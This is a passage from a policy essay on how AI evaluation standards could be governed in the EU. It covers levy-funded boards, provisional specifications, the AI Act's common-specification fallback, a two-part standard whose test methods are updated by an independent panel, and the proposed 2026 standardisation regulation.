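If a law required outside testing, an organization would still have to write the tests. It wouldn't have to work like JTC 21 or ISO, and other fields have used most of the alternatives for years.

### A full-time board with its own income

A full-time board like the FASB doesn't rely on experts whose employers pay for their time. But it still needs an income that the companies it regulates can't withdraw.

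Listed companies have funded the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) through an annual fee since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. Each company pays in proportion to its market value. The SEC reviews the fee each year, and Congress doesn't have to vote on the money. In return, the Act requires that most of the Board's trustees have no recent ties to audit firms and that the Board can change its rules by majority vote.

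The Board lost the fight over stock options in 1994, when it depended on contributions, and won in 2004, after it began receiving the levy. The levy may have made little difference, because the scandals had also discredited the opponents and the SEC supported the Board throughout. In 2009, after about six years of levy funding, the Board still changed its fair-value rules three weeks after a hostile hearing in Congress. With a levy, companies can no longer threaten to withhold money, but legislators can still threaten to take away the board's authority.

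A similar board for AI evaluation would be easy to fund. If it cost 30 million euros a year and the law covered developers with combined annual sales of 100 billion euros, a levy of 0.03% of sales would pay for it. Finding members would be harder, because many of the people who know how to test the most capable models own shares in the companies that build them.

### Provisional documents

A standards body can also publish a document with lower status than a standard while debate continues. ISO and IEC can issue a Publicly Available Specification if a simple majority of the committee's voting P-members approve it. It lasts three years, and the committee can extend it once for another three. A Technical Specification needs a two-thirds majority. A CEN Workshop Agreement has a similar lifespan to a Publicly Available Specification but needs agreement only among the workshop's participants,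 and companies can join directly.

The British standards body, BSI, publishes specifications of this kind for paying sponsors. In October 2008, after about a year and a half of work, it issued PAS 2050, a method for calculating a product's greenhouse gas emissions. The sponsors were Britain's environment ministry and the Carbon Trust, a company the government had set up. ISO published its own method as a Technical Specification in 2013 and as a full standard in 2018. Companies therefore had a common method ten years before the full international standard, and BSI revised it once in that time.

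A sponsor may get the method it wants. PAS 2050 had a government sponsor, but a large AI developer could just as easily pay for a testing specification, which could become usual practice across the industry before anyone else had drafted an alternative.

Provisional documents may also be quick only because nobody has to follow them. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation that would let "interim deliverables" support conformity while full standards are still in development, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Small-business groups welcome the idea. The president of one of them, SMEunited, says in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that citing technical specifications could give small firms the presumption of conformity sooner. But if provisional texts could support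 conformity, companies would have the same reason to fight over them as over standards. Simcoe found that internet committees slowed down most over the documents they endorsed, so some of the time saved would probably be lost.

### A government fallback

If one side gains from delay, a committee needs some outside threat to make it finish. The AI Act provides one in Article 41, which lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", technical requirements that it issues as a binding EU act. It can do so only under certain conditions:

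- It has asked the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, and they refused the request, missed the deadline, didn't comply with the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights.
- It hasn't cited a harmonised standard covering the requirement in the Official Journal, and doesn't expect to within a reasonable period.

The Commission must also consult the Act's advisory forum and put its draft to a committee of member states. A provider that follows the specification gets the same presumption of conformity as it would by following a harmonised standard, while a provider that doesn't follow it must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specification.

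For accuracy and robustness, CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline and the Commission has cited no standards, so the only open question under Article 41 is what counts as a reasonable period. The Commission can't use Article 41 for general-purpose models yet because it has never requested a standard for them. It could set common rules for these models by another route if the AI Office found the code of practice inadequate.

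In July 2022 the Commission used this power to adopt common specifications for high-risk medical laboratory tests, such as those that screen donated blood. The specifications set specific pass levels. For example, a first-line HIV antibody test must correctly clear at least 99.5% of uninfected donors. But they came about five weeks after the law they support had begun to apply, and companies had until July 2024 to follow them, so a government can be late too. The officials could also draw on decades of experience with blood screening and on earlier EU specifications with similar figures, while no comparable record exists for tests of whether a model can hack.

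Industry groups object to the fallback. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* (2025) warns of a "parallel structure" that would undermine the partnership between the public and private sectors. The signatories would lose influence if officials wrote the requirements, so their objection is unsurprising. But Sweden's trade authority, Kommerskollegium, has similar doubts and no such stake. Its *Common Specifications* counts ten EU laws that already allow such specifications and points out that nobody knows how the Commission will draft them, whom it will involve, or whether the process will be as open as the one it replaces.

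EU negotiators addressed part of this in a deal of 9 June 2026 on a separate group of product laws. Under the deal, the Commission can skip the request to the standards bodies only as a last resort, according to *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. It must then report on the alternatives that failed. The power lasts 48 months. The deal also encourages the Commission, but doesn't oblige it, to name any third parties who help with the drafting. An obligation would have been better, given the complaints about consultants in the drafting of the AI code.

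### Paying people who have no commercial stake

Besides its fellowships for individual experts, the EU gives grants to CEN and CENELEC, which they can use to hire outsiders when a committee lacks technical knowledge or a range of views, according to the European Commission.

A more serious effort would still be cheap. Paying one full-time independent expert 120,000 euros a year for each of the ten areas of the AI Act request would cost 1.2 million euros annually. That is more than three times what the EU gives the trade unions for all their standards work, but much less than a single large developer could spend on the same committee.

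The results so far are hard to judge, because JTC 21 was late even with paid experts and nobody has published a comparison of drafts with and without them. If academic and non-profit authors slow standards down, as Simcoe's less certain result suggests, paying independent experts makes the process more balanced but somewhat slower. It also makes those experts dependent on whoever awards the grants. Ashton reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, has warned about funding constraints and wants the law to name the groups entitled to money, which would make it harder to punish a group for being difficult.

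### Naming employers and clients

Disclosure addresses the problem of people from the same company representing different countries. It costs very little, and no one has to leave the committee. The Internet Engineering Task Force has published its drafts and emails for decades, and companies have continued to attend its meetings.

The Ombudsman's suggestions to the Commission on openness aren't binding, but the proposed EU regulation would be. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), a Greek analysis of the proposal, reports that standards bodies would have to publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard. People would then no longer need to search LinkedIn to identify participants, but the list would reveal less about whom consultants represent unless they also had to name their clients.

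Some experts may speak less frankly if outsiders can link them to a position. Publishing a list of participants with their employers and clients, but no transcript, would avoid most of this problem. Disclosure also reveals bias without removing it. In 1994, the FASB retreated even though everyone knew which companies opposed it.

### Splitting the standard in two

Some parts of an evaluation standard go out of date much faster than others. If all the parts are in one document, the committee has to reopen the whole text to replace a leaked test task. A standards body could instead keep the test methods separate from the requirements. The full committee would agree on a stable part that states what a developer must show, and a small panel could change the test methods every few months.

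A standard might cover whether a model gives novices dangerous help with hacking. The committee might decide to protect against someone with no hacking experience and a $10,000 budget who is trying to break into a small company's network.

| Matter | Stable part | Test methods |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Whether such a person could complete an intrusion with the model's help | Which steps of an intrusion to test |
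| Tasks | Realistic, secret, and replaced if they leak | The 80 tasks now in use |
| Effort | Everything the attacker could buy for 10,000 dollars | Tools, attempts and tokens |
| Scoring | Chance of at least one success, with a margin of error | The formula and the grader |
| Pass level | No more than 5% of such attackers would succeed | The test score that corresponds to 5% |
| Who tests | An outsider with access to a version without safeguards | Qualifications and security checks for testers |
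| Reporting | Every run and every setting | The form to fill in |

The committee could change the stable part only through its ordinary procedure. A legislature or regulator would have to approve the pass level, because how much danger the public should accept isn't a technical question. A panel of perhaps nine people from public institutes and universities, none with shares in any developer, would change the methods by majority vote after a month of public comment. The panel could replace leaked tasks in a week. The committee could overturn a change with a two-thirds vote, but the change would stay in force until then. An objector would therefore have to gather a majority, whereas in an ordinary committee it can block a change just by withholding agreement.

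At 5 dollars per million tokens, 10,000 dollars buys two billion tokens, or fifty attempts at 40 million tokens each. If the price falls to one dollar, the same attacker can afford 250 attempts. The panel would then have to raise the number, even though the stable part had not changed. A standard fixed at fifty attempts would become more lenient without anyone deciding to relax it.

The panel also has to keep the test equally strict when it replaces tasks. Suppose three older comparison models scored 20%, 40% and 60% on the old tasks and score 10%, 20% and 30% on the new ones. The new tasks are evidently about twice as hard, so a maximum allowed score of 30% has to become 15%. If the panel left it at 30%, a model that would have failed the old test with 50% would pass the new one with about 25%. Examination boards make the same adjustment, called equating, so that a harder paper doesn't lower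 students' grades. Open-weight models are convenient for this comparison because the panel can keep its own copies.

Frequent updates also reduce the money at stake in each dispute. In the earlier war of attrition, two firms fought over 60 million euros for an expected 30 months. If that prize came from having a method in force for ten years, having one in force for six months would be worth 3 million, and the expected delay would fall to 1.5 months. Over ten years the firms would have twenty such contests and waste as much money in total. But an older version of the method would be in force during each contest, so there would always be a test.

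#### Encryption and car safety

The US government's standard for encryption products, FIPS 140, has worked roughly this way for about 25 years. The Secretary of Commerce approves the main text, which has had only three versions, in 1994, 2001 and 2019. The main text requires products to use approved algorithms, among other things, but NIST's staff keep the lists of those algorithms separately and revise the testing guidance several times in a typical year. NIST's computers also generate fresh inputs for each test of an algorithm, so a company can't prepare for them.

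A small body can also be influenced by a determined, expert party and be slow to listen to outsiders, as NIST was with encryption. In 2006 it recommended a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, had promoted. Cryptographers warned in 2007 that whoever had chosen the generator's constants might be able to predict its output. NIST did not advise against using it until 2013, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness, and dropped it in 2014. A larger committee might not have done better, since an ISO standard included the same generator.

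Car safety has a similar division of labour. The law sets minimum requirements, and Euro NCAP rates new models from zero to five stars. Its members include governments and motoring clubs but no carmakers. It has recently revised its tests every two or three years, and from 2026 the cycle is fixed at three. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, mostly because the tests had become harder and the car lacked newer safety equipment.

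The American government runs its own star ratings for car safety and can change the tests without a vote in Congress. It made a large revision in 2008 and, apart from adding automatic braking in 2015, didn't complete another until late 2024. So giving one body the power to update its methods doesn't ensure that it will. The stable part should set a deadline for the panel to act and a consequence for missing it.

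Encryption and crash testing are imperfect precedents for AI evaluation. An encryption algorithm's output is either right or wrong, and a crash dummy measures forces that engineers know how to relate to injuries. Nobody yet knows very well how an AI model's score on 80 tasks relates to what a novice could do with it. Finding out would require trials with human volunteers, repeated as models changed.

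#### Where the pressure would go

The strongest objection is that the choice of method can determine the result. In the table, the committee sets the limit at 5% of attackers, but the panel decides which test score corresponds to 5%. The FASB would have been in the same position if Congress had let it require companies to expense options at fair value but had fixed volatility at zero. Developers would lobby the panel instead of the committee, and they would have only nine people to persuade.

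For that reason the panel should publish the data behind each change, including the comparison models' scores before and after. Outsiders could then see whether the new version of the test is easier to pass. This protects against a lenient panel better than balanced membership does, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

A panel without developers would also lack some of their knowledge. Developers know best which tools and instructions get the most out of their own models, and they control the versions without safeguards. A company has some reason to share this knowledge and access while it has a seat and a vote, but may provide only what the law requires if it loses them. The AI Office can require documents, but it can't easily tell whether an engineer has left out a technique that would double a model's score. METR saw the most at Anthropic when the company had agreed to give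 it access.

The loss may be smaller than it looks. Most large developers signed the EU code even though they had no vote on it, and a developer would still want to correct a panel that was about to overstate its model's abilities. It would have much less reason to correct an understatement, so the panel would need its own staff to search for better methods, and perhaps a rule that developers must disclose any set-up that gives higher scores than the official test.

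Members of JTC 21 protested when the emergency measures of October 2025 handed whole drafts to small groups. They might object less if the committee kept control of the requirements and delegated only the methods.

EU law is a bigger obstacle. The presumption of conformity applies only to the edition of a standard that the Commission has assessed and cited. If every change of method needed a new citation, the panel's updates would arrive too late for the models they were meant for. The Commission could cite only the stable part of the standard, but a developer that passed the current test would then have less legal certainty. EU case law also limits how much discretion the institutions can delegate to outside bodies, so the panel might have to sit inside a public authority such as the AI Office.

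The EU code comes close to being the stable part of a standard, but it lacks a panel that says each quarter which attackers are relevant and which methods are state of the art.

### Expiry dates

Standards often outlive their usefulness because confirming an old text takes less work than revising it. If a standard has an expiry date, it lapses unless somebody acts to keep it. Certificates can also expire, and those issued under FIPS 140 normally last five years, so a product can't rely forever on having passed an old test.

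An expiry date alone is a crude way to retire test methods. A method could also expire when a certain share of its tasks has leaked, or when it no longer distinguishes between models, for example when the three best models all score above 90%.

An expiry date can easily help developers that dislike a test, because they only have to prevent its renewal, and committees are prone to delay. The effect depends heavily on what replaces the expired test. If nothing does, developers gain by stalling. If every new model instead needs an individual assessment by a public authority until the panel agrees on a new test, developers lose time and money by stalling, as the makers of radio equipment did when their standards were late.

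### The EU's proposed standardisation regulation

The Commission published its proposal on 6 October 2026, according to Austrian Standards' *Wie Standards über Europas Zukunft entscheiden* (2026). It would replace the 2012 regulation. The reasons for the proposal, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), include the unclear legal status of harmonised standards and their poor fit with fast-moving technologies, particularly software.

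The proposal takes up several of the remedies above:

- Binding deadlines for the standards the Commission requests, with performance indicators and a digital platform to monitor progress, as Eunews reports.
- Common specifications as a fallback.
- Requests to other standards organisations, besides CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, for urgent or highly specialised work.
- Wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under certain conditions.
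- Stronger duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and lower costs for small firms.
- Free access to standards that support EU law.
- An expert centre to coordinate the work, which The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* describes as providing "strategic steering".

The Commission estimates that the faster procedures would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. If preparation began now, harmonised standards for general-purpose models would arrive at the end of 2030, rather than around January 2033 at the old pace.

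A binding deadline is also only as effective as the penalty for missing it. JTC 21 missed both of its deadlines. The fallback to common specifications could serve as the penalty, but the details are disputed. According to the Greek analysis, the June deal started from a different procedure for common specifications than the one in this proposal. The analysis urges the Commission to use a single approach, and only in emergencies.

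Opening the system to more organisations could help AI evaluation more than the deadlines. The Commission could turn to a body that already knows how to test models and doesn't need 35 countries to agree. It could perhaps even cite a harmonised standard for what developers must show and an outside specification for the methods, which together would work like a two-part standard. But a developer-led body could also apply, so the conditions for choosing a body matter a great deal. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, had argued against adding more official European bodies because that would dilute industry's contribution. Small firms have a stronger case for this complaint, since they can barely afford to follow the existing committees. EUbusiness reports that their groups fear fragmentation and worry that the cost of free access will come out of the money for their experts.

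Others want to change who decides as well as how fast. Ashton reports that ANEC would replace the current system with a permanent, independent body of legal and technical experts inside the Commission, which could check standards against fundamental rights. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) would keep fundamental rights and ethical values out of standards altogether and have legislators write laws detailed enough to leave the committees little discretion. For AI evaluation, the legislature, rather than JTC 21, would decide how much discrimination or danger is acceptable. Legislation would probably take longer, but the committee would have less to argue about.

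Orgalim wants to keep the industry-led system but make it faster, with binding periods of 9 to 12 months for standardisation requests, shorter voting periods and no separate time for translation. These steps would save months on paperwork, but they wouldn't settle a disagreement over whether an evaluation should use fifty attempts or one.

The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and lobbying over it has begun. On 3 December 2026, three small-business groups called for stronger representation of small firms in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). EU laws of this size usually take more than a year to negotiate, so the new rules will probably come too late for the accuracy and robustness standards that providers need by December 2027.
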